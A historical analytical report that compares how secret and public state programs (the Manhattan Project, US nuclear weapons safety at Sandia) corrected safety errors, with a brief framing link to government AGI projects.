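# Secret and Public State Technology Programs: Which Corrected Their Safety Errors Better

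## What counts as secret, as public and as a corrected error

Since the Second World War, governments have built some of the most dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons, reactors, crewed spacecraft and laboratories for deadly pathogens. A state megaproject is a very large technology program that a government funds and directs. Some megaprojects were secret, with information about them classified, or legally restricted to people with a security clearance. Others were public, and outsiders could by default learn of their existence, budgets, main designs and accidents. All of them made safety errors, which are flaws in design, procedure or judgment that could cause unintended serious harm. This report compares how well secret and public programs in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain corrected those errors. The comparison is also relevant to artificial general intelligence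 (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as people at nearly all intellectual work, because a government that set out to build it would have to decide how much of the work to hide.

Accident counts cannot show whether secret or public programs corrected their errors better, because secrecy removes some errors from the record. The programs also do not divide neatly into two groups, because a government can keep one kind of secret without keeping others.

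### Four kinds of secrecy

The most complete kind of secrecy hides a program's existence. Israel, South Africa and, until 1998, India and Pakistan developed nuclear weapons this way, as the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Hiding anything large is difficult. Soviet crews in Cuba in 1962 laid out their air-defense batteries in the same star pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognized it from the air. A state that hides its bomb also cannot test it at full scale, and engineers find it harder to make an untested design safe. South Africa's engineers judged their first device to be "an unqualified design" that could not meet the safety specifications they were then developing.

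More often a government admits that the program exists but classifies its designs. It may also compartmentalize the staff, giving even cleared people only the information their own task requires, so the designer of a valve may never learn what flows through it. Lastly, it may withhold the accident record. Crews at other sites can still learn from an accident that managers keep out of the newspapers, but if managers also hide it from crews who run the same equipment, those crews may repeat it.

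An aircraft carrier can be public in one respect, secret in another, and open among its own crew. The public knows that the US Navy has carriers, and the Navy classifies much about their weapons, but the people who land aircraft talk constantly over several channels and check one another's work. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship might be listening while crews set the machinery that stops a single landing aircraft. Calling such a ship simply "secret" or "public" would leave out most of what affects its safety.

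### From a warning to a fix

Correction also has stages. Someone has to notice the problem and report it to people with the power to act. Those people have to decide that it needs fixing, and engineers or operators have to make the fix. Then everyone who runs similar equipment has to learn the lesson.

Sagan's account of American nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 includes failures at several of these points. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth on a scheduled test flight. Nobody responsible noticed the danger, because they hadn't considered how the launch would look to Soviet intelligence if it had learned of the warheads. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently. People there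 noticed, but when investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. On October 28, the air defense command received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape, and the officers on duty mistook the simulation for an attack. According to Sagan, the commands changed none of the relevant procedures after these incidents and repeated the accident-prone operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

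In the Malmstrom case, the generals and officials deceived by the altered evidence had every right to see the real evidence, but their own subordinates, rather than classification, kept it from them.

Managers can make bad decisions even when they have the facts. They may come to accept a repeated departure from the design because it has not yet caused disaster, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in work on NASA, named the normalization of deviance. Fixes can also be partial. Correction lag is therefore the time from the first documented credible warning to a fix that covers all affected systems. Suppose an engineer writes a memorandum in 1960, managers accept it in 1962, the factory changes new units from 1964, and crews refit the last of the old ones in 1970. The lag is ten years, though an official history might well count only the two years to acceptance or the four years to the first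 changed units. If the fix never came, the lag has only a lower bound.

Deciding whether a warning was "credible" takes judgment. After any accident, someone can find a memo that seems to have predicted it, but managers at the time may have received many similar ones. A warning counts for more if it came from someone with relevant knowledge, described a specific way the system could fail, and reached someone able to investigate.

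Warnings travel through three channels, and each can work in a secret program or fail in a public one. Internal dissent is a warning or objection from someone working in the program. Outside scrutiny is examination by people who do not answer to the program's managers. These can include journalists, legislators and cleared outsiders (people who have a security clearance and access to the program's secrets but do not belong to it). Incident disclosure means telling operators, other sites, a regulator or the public about an accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not).

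### Two theories of accidents in dangerous organizations

Researchers disagree about how well any organization can do this. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. He argued that in a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that no one could have foreseen. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for components to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. It defines tight coupling as a condition in which a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little slack in which to recover. Adding safety devices can make matters worse. In 1966, a piece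 of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

Sagan added politics to this account. Senior people have reason to blame an accident on a junior operator, because this clears the senior people of responsibility and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they report as little as they can. A strong organizational culture may not help, because loyal members worry about the organization's reputation and come to disdain outsiders and dissenters.

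High reliability theory began in the mid-1980s, when a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts noticed that some hazardous organizations failed far less often than Perrow's reasoning would suggest. They studied air traffic control, an electric utility and two aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of the theorists' premise, which is that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". Rochlin and colleagues attributed the carriers' reliability to overlapping checks, continuous training, and officers and senior crew who knew several jobs besides their own. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, and superiors would not punish a mistaken halt.

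Neither side's evidence is as strong as its conclusions. Dulac and colleagues object that the Berkeley group chose systems with plenty of slack, because air traffic controllers deliberately keep aircraft well apart and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. They also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considered no remedy except redundancy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Perrow accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied, as Bourrier (2011) reports in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*. La Porte denied that the two theories competed. Sagan set them against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using American nuclear weapons as the test. Robertson's review of the book lists among its cases the missile crisis and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber at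 Thule in Greenland. Sagan sided more with Perrow but conceded, in a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military did worse than anyone had known and better than anyone should have expected.

Normal accident theory implies fairly directly that secrecy harms safety. Sagan argues that covert weapons programs are "inherently less safe" because tight compartmentalization makes thorough safety monitoring unlikely and, without public debate, nobody challenges narrow military or bureaucratic interests. One can add that compartmentalization should make interactive complexity more dangerous, since people who see only one component can't work out how it will affect the rest.

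The Berkeley group did not offer a theory of secrecy, so its implications have to be inferred. Nothing on the flight deck depends on the public hearing the radio traffic, so a program closed to the world could be highly reliable if information moves freely inside it. Compartmentalization would make this harder, because it removes the eavesdropping and the knowledge of other people's jobs that caught errors on the carriers. Bourrier also explains that, by the group's original definition, a high reliability organization exists only where society imposes a norm of failure-free operation. If society cannot see the failures, or does not know that the program exists, it is hard to see who would impose the norm, though cleared outsiders might.

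So both theories imply that compartmentalization makes errors harder to correct. They differ on whether an organization that is closed to outsiders but open internally can correct itself well. Historical cases can test this.

### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

The best argument for secrecy is that people admit mistakes more readily when the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A manager who expects a public inquiry also has one more reason to find a culprit quickly. Secrecy also protects against sabotage and theft, since a thief could use a published list of the weak points in a weapons store. And it may shelter engineers from political pressure, including pressure to keep launch dates for the public's sake. Dulac and colleagues describe how NASA, under pressure to justify its spending, sped up Space Shuttle launches at the expense of maintenance and testing.

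That last point is the weakest, since secret programs have patrons too. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a test missile to be flown eight hundred kilometers across China with a live nuclear warhead. According to Sagan, Nie understood the risk but believed the weapons program needed a dramatic success to protect it from political radicals.

The argument for openness is that more people check the work, including people whose careers do not depend on it, and that a warning is harder to bury once outsiders know about it. Even writers on high reliability want some outside scrutiny. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* lists external review as one way a high-reliability organization can find out how it is really performing. The objection is that outsiders may not know enough to tell a grave warning from a trivial one, and that publicity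 can draw attention to whichever hazard is most vivid.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of secrecy. The danger of theft is a reason to classify designs and the layout of storage sites, but a poor reason to hide an accident from the crew at the next base. People who report errors must not suffer for it if they are to be candid, and managers can arrange this by publishing the finding without the reporter's name. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urges nuclear states to make a similar distinction between truly confidential information and information that regulators and the public need. This distinction is hard to make because an honest accident report often reveals something about the design, and the officials who decide what to cut usually belong to the organization that had the accident.

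### Why accident counts mislead

Suppose that two programs each make 100 errors, and that outsiders eventually learn of 30% of the errors in the secret program and 90% of those in the public one. With 30 known errors against 90, the secret program looks three times as safe, though both made the same number of errors. The secret program would have to make 300 errors for its known total to match the public program's.

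Hidden errors can also make a secret program look worse than it is. Suppose its staff promptly fixed 60 of 100 errors and neglected 40. Outsiders hear of only 6 of the fixed errors, because the rest stay in classified files. They hear of 24 of the neglected ones, because neglected errors tend to end in accidents and inquiries. The record again holds 30 errors, but 80% of them went uncorrected, while the true figure is 40%. Secrecy can also distort correction lag. If the earliest warnings remain classified, the lag is measured from a later date and the program seems quicker than it was.

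American nuclear weapons had what Princeton University Press, describing *The Limits of Safety*, calls an "apparently excellent safety record", until Sagan found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. Errors also go unrecorded without any intent to hide them. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million engine settings (four per landing), with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. But Rochlin and colleagues mention in a note that the Navy treated a wrong setting corrected in time as "nonreportable", so nobody documented these errors and we don't know how often the crews came close to losing an aircraft.

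Even a complete count would need a denominator, because ten accidents in a hundred flights is a much worse record than ten in ten thousand. Dulac and colleagues insist on accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and point out that aircraft carrier landings, the standard example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate.

Programs also differ in ways unrelated to secrecy. One is the type of government, although democracies do not always supervise their programs closely. Sagan notes that political leaders in India, a firmly democratic state, did not thoroughly supervise its nuclear weapons complex. Hazards also differ in how visible they are, since people can see a rocket explode on the pad but may mistake an infection that escaped from a laboratory for a natural outbreak. War changes the risks commanders will accept. Dulac and colleagues argue that a carrier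 that would cancel flights in bad weather during an exercise may launch them in combat, although they could find no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war. Programs also differ in resources. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed in so much uranium that, in one inspector's opinion, a rifle bullet could have set it off. Sagan cites this as an example of what happens when a state lacks the resources for safe design. But Iraq's program was also secret and served a dictatorship, so the flaw cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. Comparisons are more informative when most factors other than secrecy are the same, as with two programs in one country with similar hazards, or a single program before and after outsiders gained access to it.

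## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the US Army. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats the project as a reference case for later technologies such as AI. It puts the workforce at a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and the total number who ever worked on the project at around 500,000. Few of them knew what they were making. Groves hid the project's existence, classified its designs, compartmentalized its staff and controlled news of its accidents, so it was secret in every sense described above.

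### Who knew what

In his 1962 memoir, Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security. According to the Nuclear Museum, William Wilcox, who worked at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to call uranium by its codename, "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, argued that physicists could not solve a problem they were forbidden to discuss. Groves reluctantly made an exception and let the cleared scientific staff meet at a weekly colloquium, where they heard about progress and difficulties across the whole laboratory. The exception covered only a small part of the project. By Ord's figures, Los Alamos received 4% of the project's money and Oak Ridge 60%.

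In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his time as a junior physicist there, Feynman recalled complaining at general meetings that the bomb documents were kept in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks. When the physicist Edward Teller replied that he kept his most important secrets in his desk drawer, Feynman slipped out of the meeting and emptied the drawer from underneath. The laboratory later got cabinets with combination locks. This was a security flaw, not a safety error, but a very junior physicist could raise it in front of everyone.

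Even at Los Alamos, many people knew little about the project. The Army had sent young technicians to run the calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and the group finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also found a faster way to correct mistakes, by recomputing about ten punched cards around an error instead of a whole deck of fifty. The group also sped up because Feynman had replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and because it had learned to run several problems at once.

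Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Oak Ridge site for Groves, liked to tell how young women working the controls of the uranium plant had out-produced scientists with doctorates in a contest. The American Nuclear Society's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* gives his explanation that the women "were trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations of the dials. Those investigations slowed uranium production, but they might have been a good way to find faults.

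### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. A neutron that splits a uranium-235 nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and if on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. The amount of material needed for this is called the critical mass, and it depends on the surroundings. For a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal, it is about 50 kilograms. A thick shell of dense material reflects escaping neutrons back into the sphere and lowers the critical mass to about 16 kilograms. Water lowers it much further, because collisions with hydrogen slow the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists one accident, at Los Alamos in 1949, in a solution that held only about a kilogram of uranium-235.

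According to Feynman, Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, "20 kilograms or whatever it was", and knew that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once, so they concluded that there was no danger. They had not accounted for water, which reduces the amount of enriched uranium needed for a chain reaction. The workers could not correct them, since most did not know that they were handling a nuclear explosive.

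Los Alamos discovered the danger by accident, while trying to fix a measurement problem at Oak Ridge. The plant kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, despite instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted. Walking through the plant, he saw men wheeling a large bottle of green uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and asked why not. According to Feynman, the Army first responded that the workers were now upset, which showed why information should not have reached them.

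Oppenheimer told Segrè to survey the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely accumulate. Robert Christy's group studied solutions, and Feynman's studied dry powder in boxes. Christy was to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through a wall.

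The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the engineers safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Oppenheimer had expected resistance and had told Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its conditions were met. Feynman insisted that the engineers be given a full explanation, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes.

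The remedies were as simple as adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes farther apart. The engineers also set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant that would handle the enriched material. When Feynman returned a few months later, they told him that no single stuck valve could now cause a dangerous accumulation. Unable to read the blueprints, he pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had, by luck, picked a valve that could cause such an accumulation, a flaw they had missed even though they understood the hazard.

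Feynman thought that the plant he visited "would have blown up", but he gave this talk some thirty years later, told the story for laughs, and was not careful with details. In it he gives the decimal expansion of 1/243 as that of 1/273. Paxton (1980), in *Historical Perspective of Criticality Safety in the United States*, gives a calmer account that does not mention Segrè or Feynman. Paxton, a criticality specialist at Los Alamos, agrees that the engineers had to design the wartime plants without reliable criticality data but calls the lack "not crucial". The chemical plant at Hanford, in Washington State, had generous margins, and the uranium in Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant was too thin a gas to sustain a reaction.

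Paxton and Feynman were largely describing different equipment. Paxton meant equipment that held gas, and Feynman meant vats, evaporators and boxes of powder. Paxton also concedes that the gas could condense if it cooled, or leave solid deposits if damp air leaked in, and that calculation only partly met the need for guidance until experiments began in 1945. Paxton is closer to the truth about the size of the danger. A criticality accident can kill the people beside the vat, but it does not destroy the factory. McLaughlin and colleagues compare its effects to those of a small chemical explosion on a laboratory bench.

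Writers also differ about whom to blame. *Searching for a response* (2019) describes Feynman as a "safety supervisor" sent to prevent disasters caused by inexpert technicians. By Feynman's own account, the Army had deliberately kept the technicians inexpert.

The correction seems to have come within months of Segrè's visit, and it came before the plant held dangerous quantities of material. It is harder to tell whether it prevented an accident. McLaughlin and colleagues know of no accident in any uranium or plutonium processing plant during roughly the first decade of such work, but they attribute this mainly to the small amounts of material available at the time.

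### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to think about bomb design. Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off others nearby, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this so seriously that he travelled to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project. Hans Bethe, another theorist there, checked Teller's assumptions and concluded that ignition was impossible because the heated air would lose energy too fast.

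The fullest surviving treatment is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, since a fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Even on assumptions chosen to favor ignition, they found that the loss was always larger, though the margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures far above any that the bombs of the time could produce. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first three bombs exploded.

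Although the Manhattan Project was secret, its theorists felt free to raise the alarming idea that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the project investigated and reached the right answer. But only a handful of people had both the clearance and the knowledge to check the calculation, and they worked closely together. No second team reviewed it before the first test. Other wartime errors show what an independent team can add. Ord recounts that American scientists spent two years considering only a uranium bomb that relied on slow neutrons, which would have fizzled, until the British program told them of the problem and the solution. British and German physicists each mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons. The Americans corrected the British error, but the Germans never found theirs. Los Alamos could also make mistakes in this kind of physics. In 1954 its designers overlooked a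 reaction in lithium, and the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

### Two deaths with one core

Los Alamos staff had to measure critical masses by experiment, and they often did so by hand, bringing pieces closer together while listening to a neutron counter. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, alone except for a security guard, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. The bricks reflected neutrons, and each one brought the sphere nearer to critical. He accidentally dropped one onto the stack. He pushed it off at once, but the burst of radiation had already given him a fatal dose, and he died the following month.

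The laboratory had reason to know better before Daghlian's accident, because its experimenters had already seen an accidental chain reaction and had a crude way of working from behind a shield. Earlier in 1945, a team had repeatedly dropped a cylinder of enriched uranium through a ring of uranium hydride to produce a brief burst of neutrons. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes the team standing behind a wall of concrete blocks and releasing the cylinder with a cord. In June, during another experiment, water leaked into a box of uranium cubes and started a chain reaction. Nobody died, and the experimenters used the material again three days later.

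After Daghlian died, the laboratory banned anyone from doing hazardous experiments alone. A second person could call for help after an accident, but experimenters still worked with their hands next to the plutonium.

Accounts of the accident often repeat a story that Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, told Louis Slotin he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way. Slotin led the critical assembly group, so he was the person best placed to act on the warning.

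On May 21, 1946, Slotin's colleague Alvin Graves asked him for a demonstration. Slotin chose the core that had killed Daghlian and began lowering a beryllium shell over it, holding one edge up with a screwdriver. Raemer Schreiber, who was working across the room, wrote an account a week later, which Malenfant reprints. Slotin had said he would do it "in about two minutes", and Schreiber had joked that he would leave if Slotin did it that fast but stay if he took half an hour. Two or three minutes after Slotin began, Schreiber turned at a noise, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. The shell had slipped shut. Slotin flipped it off within a fraction of a second, but he died nine days later. Seven other people were exposed, most of whom had no part in the experiment.

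This time the deputy director suspended all hand assembly until the laboratory had a remote-control facility. Oak Ridge also learned from the accident. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* reports that Slotin had taught Dixon Callihan the hand technique only weeks before the accident, and that Callihan later designed an Oak Ridge facility with its controls in a separate, shielded area.

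The correction took nine months from Daghlian's accident, and a second man, Slotin, died in that time. Wartime urgency cannot explain the delay, because Japan had announced its surrender about a week before Daghlian's accident. Slotin died in peacetime, though his colleagues were busy preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997) reprints a later history in which Paxton nevertheless attributes the continued use of hand experiments to wartime urgency.

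Compartmentalization cannot explain Slotin's accident at Los Alamos. Workers at Oak Ridge had lacked knowledge that a lecture could supply, but the people around Slotin's table were among the best-informed in the world on the subject, and they trusted him. Schreiber opposed any attempt to fix legal blame, but thought that if anyone tried, nearly everyone in the room should share it, "since the rest of us knew enough about critical assemblies" to object, and no one had. He noted that they had nominally followed the existing rules, and he doubted that new ones would prevent further accidents. Among other changes, he wanted several people to review each plan, each with a veto, and an observer at each new assembly to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also thought that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job.

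Newspapers reported that Daghlian had died of burns in an industrial accident. The laboratory was more open about the radiation that killed Slotin, but it praised the quick reaction that had protected his colleagues, which drew attention to his courage rather than his method. The National Safety Council honored the project for its safety record in December 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, official statistics recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries from January 1943 to June 1945, about 62% below private industry. These statistics exclude Daghlian's accident, which happened two months later.

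### Fallout from the Trinity test

The project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert, on July 16, 1945. A month earlier, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned in writing about fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from a bomb's cloud. Stafford Warren, the physician who headed the project's medical section, therefore had monitors drive the roads with radiation meters while soldiers waited with trucks in case of an evacuation. The Army evacuated no one, although the monitors took some of their highest readings in a canyon about twenty miles away. They learned only afterward that a family lived nearby.

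Scientists who came to watch the Trinity test were given dark glasses and instructions, but nobody warned nearby residents. The Army told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. It no longer needed that story after the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later, but officials still did not tell people downwind that their rainwater, milk and gardens might be contaminated. Evidence of the fallout emerged when Kodak's film began to fog. Kodak physicist Julian Webb, who had worked at Oak Ridge during the war, traced the cause to radioactive packaging from an Indiana mill, but he did not publish the finding until 1949.

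The people in charge of the project had received both the warning and the measurements. Free discussion at Los Alamos helped them foresee the hazard but gave the ranchers no way to object. Within a week of the Trinity test, Warren advised Groves that any future test should have at least 150 miles of uninhabited land around it. The military held the next tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, after moving the islanders from their homes. In January 1951 the government began exploding bombs in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas. In 1990 Congress created a compensation program for people downwind of the Nevada tests, and in July 2025 it extended the program to those downwind of Trinity.

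## American nuclear weapons in fires and crashes

After the war, the laboratories handed the bombs over to the armed forces. By the 1960s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, kept some bombers in the air around the clock with live weapons aboard and others loaded beside the runway. Some of these bombers were going to crash or catch fire with their weapons aboard. By 1972 engineers at Sandia Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which designed the weapons' electrical systems, had worked out how to keep such an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. The Air Force still kept one of the older weapon types that most worried the engineers on alert bombers until June 1990.

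Much of what outsiders know about the delay comes from one of those engineers, William Stevens. His *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) is an internal history of the laboratory's work on safety, security and control. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents, requested it in 2014 and eventually published it with some passages still blacked out. Stevens took part in the disputes, names the officials he blames, and concedes that others would tell the story differently.

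### Three bomber crashes

A hydrogen bomb of the period had a plutonium core inside a shell of ordinary high explosive. To produce a nuclear explosion, the bomb's circuits had to fire detonators at several points on the shell at once, so that the blast squeezed the core evenly. If an accident caused the circuits to fire as designed, the bomb would explode at full force. If heat or impact instead set off the explosive at a single point, the blast would scatter plutonium dust, but in a well-designed bomb it would cause almost no nuclear reaction.

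The first kind of accident nearly happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 broke up in flight and released two bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out one bomb's safety pins, and the bomb then behaved as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the arming sequence until a switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped it. In two reports written the next month, which the National Security Archive has published, Sandia's investigators concluded that this switch had prevented a detonation. Charlie Burks, a Sandia engineer, later said that such switches had been operated by accident in thirty-some incidents.

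Two later crashes caused the second kind of accident. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with another aircraft over the coast of southern Spain, killing seven airmen. Three of the B-52's bombs fell on land near the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the sea. The explosive in two of the bombs that hit land went off and spread plutonium. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing contaminated ice, snow and wreckage. The Strategic Air Command cut back its airborne patrols after Palomares and ended them after Thule.

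### What fire does to a circuit

Designers had generally assumed that damage would disable a bomb and that a short circuit to ground, for instance, would be safe. After Thule, Sandia set up an independent test group under an engineer named Stan Spray, which burned, baked and crushed components to test such assumptions. Charred insulation began to conduct electricity. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a connection could flow back and rejoin it. In a real crash, fire, impact and flying debris act on the bomb in an order that nobody can predict. Current from a battery may then reach the detonators by a path that appears on no wiring diagram, such as through charred material that bypasses a switch left on "safe".

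Few designers had much reason to look for ways their circuits could fail in accidents, because information was compartmentalized and the armed forces had not shown them most of the accident record. Between 1950 and 1968, accidents and incidents involved more than a thousand weapons, and the military classed 31 of these events as serious. Robert Peurifoy, who managed weapon projects at Sandia, said that he had been unaware of many of them because he had no access to the information. He read all the known reports only after he became director of weapon development in September 1973, and he recalled that they "scared the hell out of me". Stevens had not thought that accidents posed a grave threat until 1968, when he took charge of Sandia's first nuclear safety department and gained access to the files.

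The same separation could be dangerous at the scene of an accident. In December 1964 technicians at a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. This set off a small rocket, which knocked the warhead off the missile, and it fell about 75 feet. The Air Force was ready to hoist it out without advice from the warhead's designers, but a laboratory official told the crew to wait. Engineers feared that a static discharge during the lift could cause a detonation, so they had the warhead electrically isolated from the crane. Sandia's report recommended that the laboratories go to every such accident, "whether requested or not".

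### One in a million of what?

In the 1960s a typical military specification limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million. In 1967 Carl Walske noticed that the specification did not define what the figure applied to. Walske chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident. If the figure instead meant one in a million per weapon, the national risk with about 10,000 weapons was about 1 in 100. Stevens credits Walske with this reasoning and writes that no one in authority could have accepted such a risk.

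On March 14, 1968, Walske issued separate limits for ordinary and abnormal conditions:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ per warhead over its whole lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ per warhead per accident.

Across 10,000 weapons, the first limit implies a national risk of about 1 in 100,000. In April Walske added a limit for the high explosive. If it was set off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT could not exceed one in a million.

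The discussions behind these limits began the year before the Thule accident, as did an argument inside Sandia. In late 1967 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California branch, wrote a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that many more people worked on making weapons go off reliably than on keeping them safe. Managers recalled the memorandum, keeping a single copy in a permanent file. Stevens, who had reviewed it, thought it unfair to the laboratory, but he admits that it provoked a useful debate and that the recall invited accusations of suppressing dissent. Brumleve's objection still had an effect. Walske consulted him about the new limits, and Sandia created its safety department the following year.

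No one could prove from experience that a weapon met the limits. Twenty-three weapons had been directly exposed to fire without detonating, far too few to show that the risk was as low as one in a million. Stevens therefore wanted safety devices that would respond predictably in any accident, so that safety would depend less on estimates of how likely each accident was.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

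One of the three principles of Sandia's solution was isolation. A barrier encloses the parts that fire the detonators and keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through openings controlled by sturdy switches called strong links.

Incompatibility means the strong links respond only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. One requires a specific code from the operator, which a burning cable would be very unlikely to supply even if it delivered the right voltage. The other requires the motion of a real flight to a target.

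Inoperability means that the bomb is disabled before the barrier fails. Engineers include a weak link, such as a capacitor, that the bomb needs in order to detonate but that breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by physicists, explains how this design relates to the 1968 limit. Tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This multiplication is valid only if whatever breaks one link does not also tend to break the other, and a very hot fire might damage both. The weak link is included for such extreme conditions. The report still warns that nobody could physically confirm a risk that low for every possible accident.

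These devices could not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium, as it had at Palomares and Thule, so the laboratories developed a less sensitive explosive. Ordinary high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the new kind needs more than 1,200.

### New bombs and old bombs

As director of weapon development, Peurifoy had to approve each new bomb or warhead before it entered the stockpile, and he refused to sign for any that lacked the devices. The first bomb with the complete system, a version of the B61, entered service in 1977, five years after Sandia developed the concept. When the Strategic Air Command agreed to put locks on its bombs, the cockpits needed new control boxes, and Peurifoy quietly had a generator for the coded signal added to them.

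Spray helped by persuading the designers. His group reported to senior managers instead of to the people whose work it tested, and it could not order changes. He thought this lack of power was an advantage, because designers treated him as a colleague.

Peurifoy had no veto over weapons the armed forces already held. In February 1974 he and his superior, Vice President Glenn Fowler, had a colleague propose to Sandia's senior managers that the government refit the older bombs. Two other vice presidents objected that a refit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take resources from research. In April Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military work, but he took no action.

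They then put the warning in writing in the "Fowler letter" of November 15, 1974. Fowler urged the government to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replace four others with new designs. Until then, he wanted officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and limit alert duty to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". The warning came from the designers, described how the weapons could fail, and reached people who could act. Peurifoy recalled that it caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the risk.

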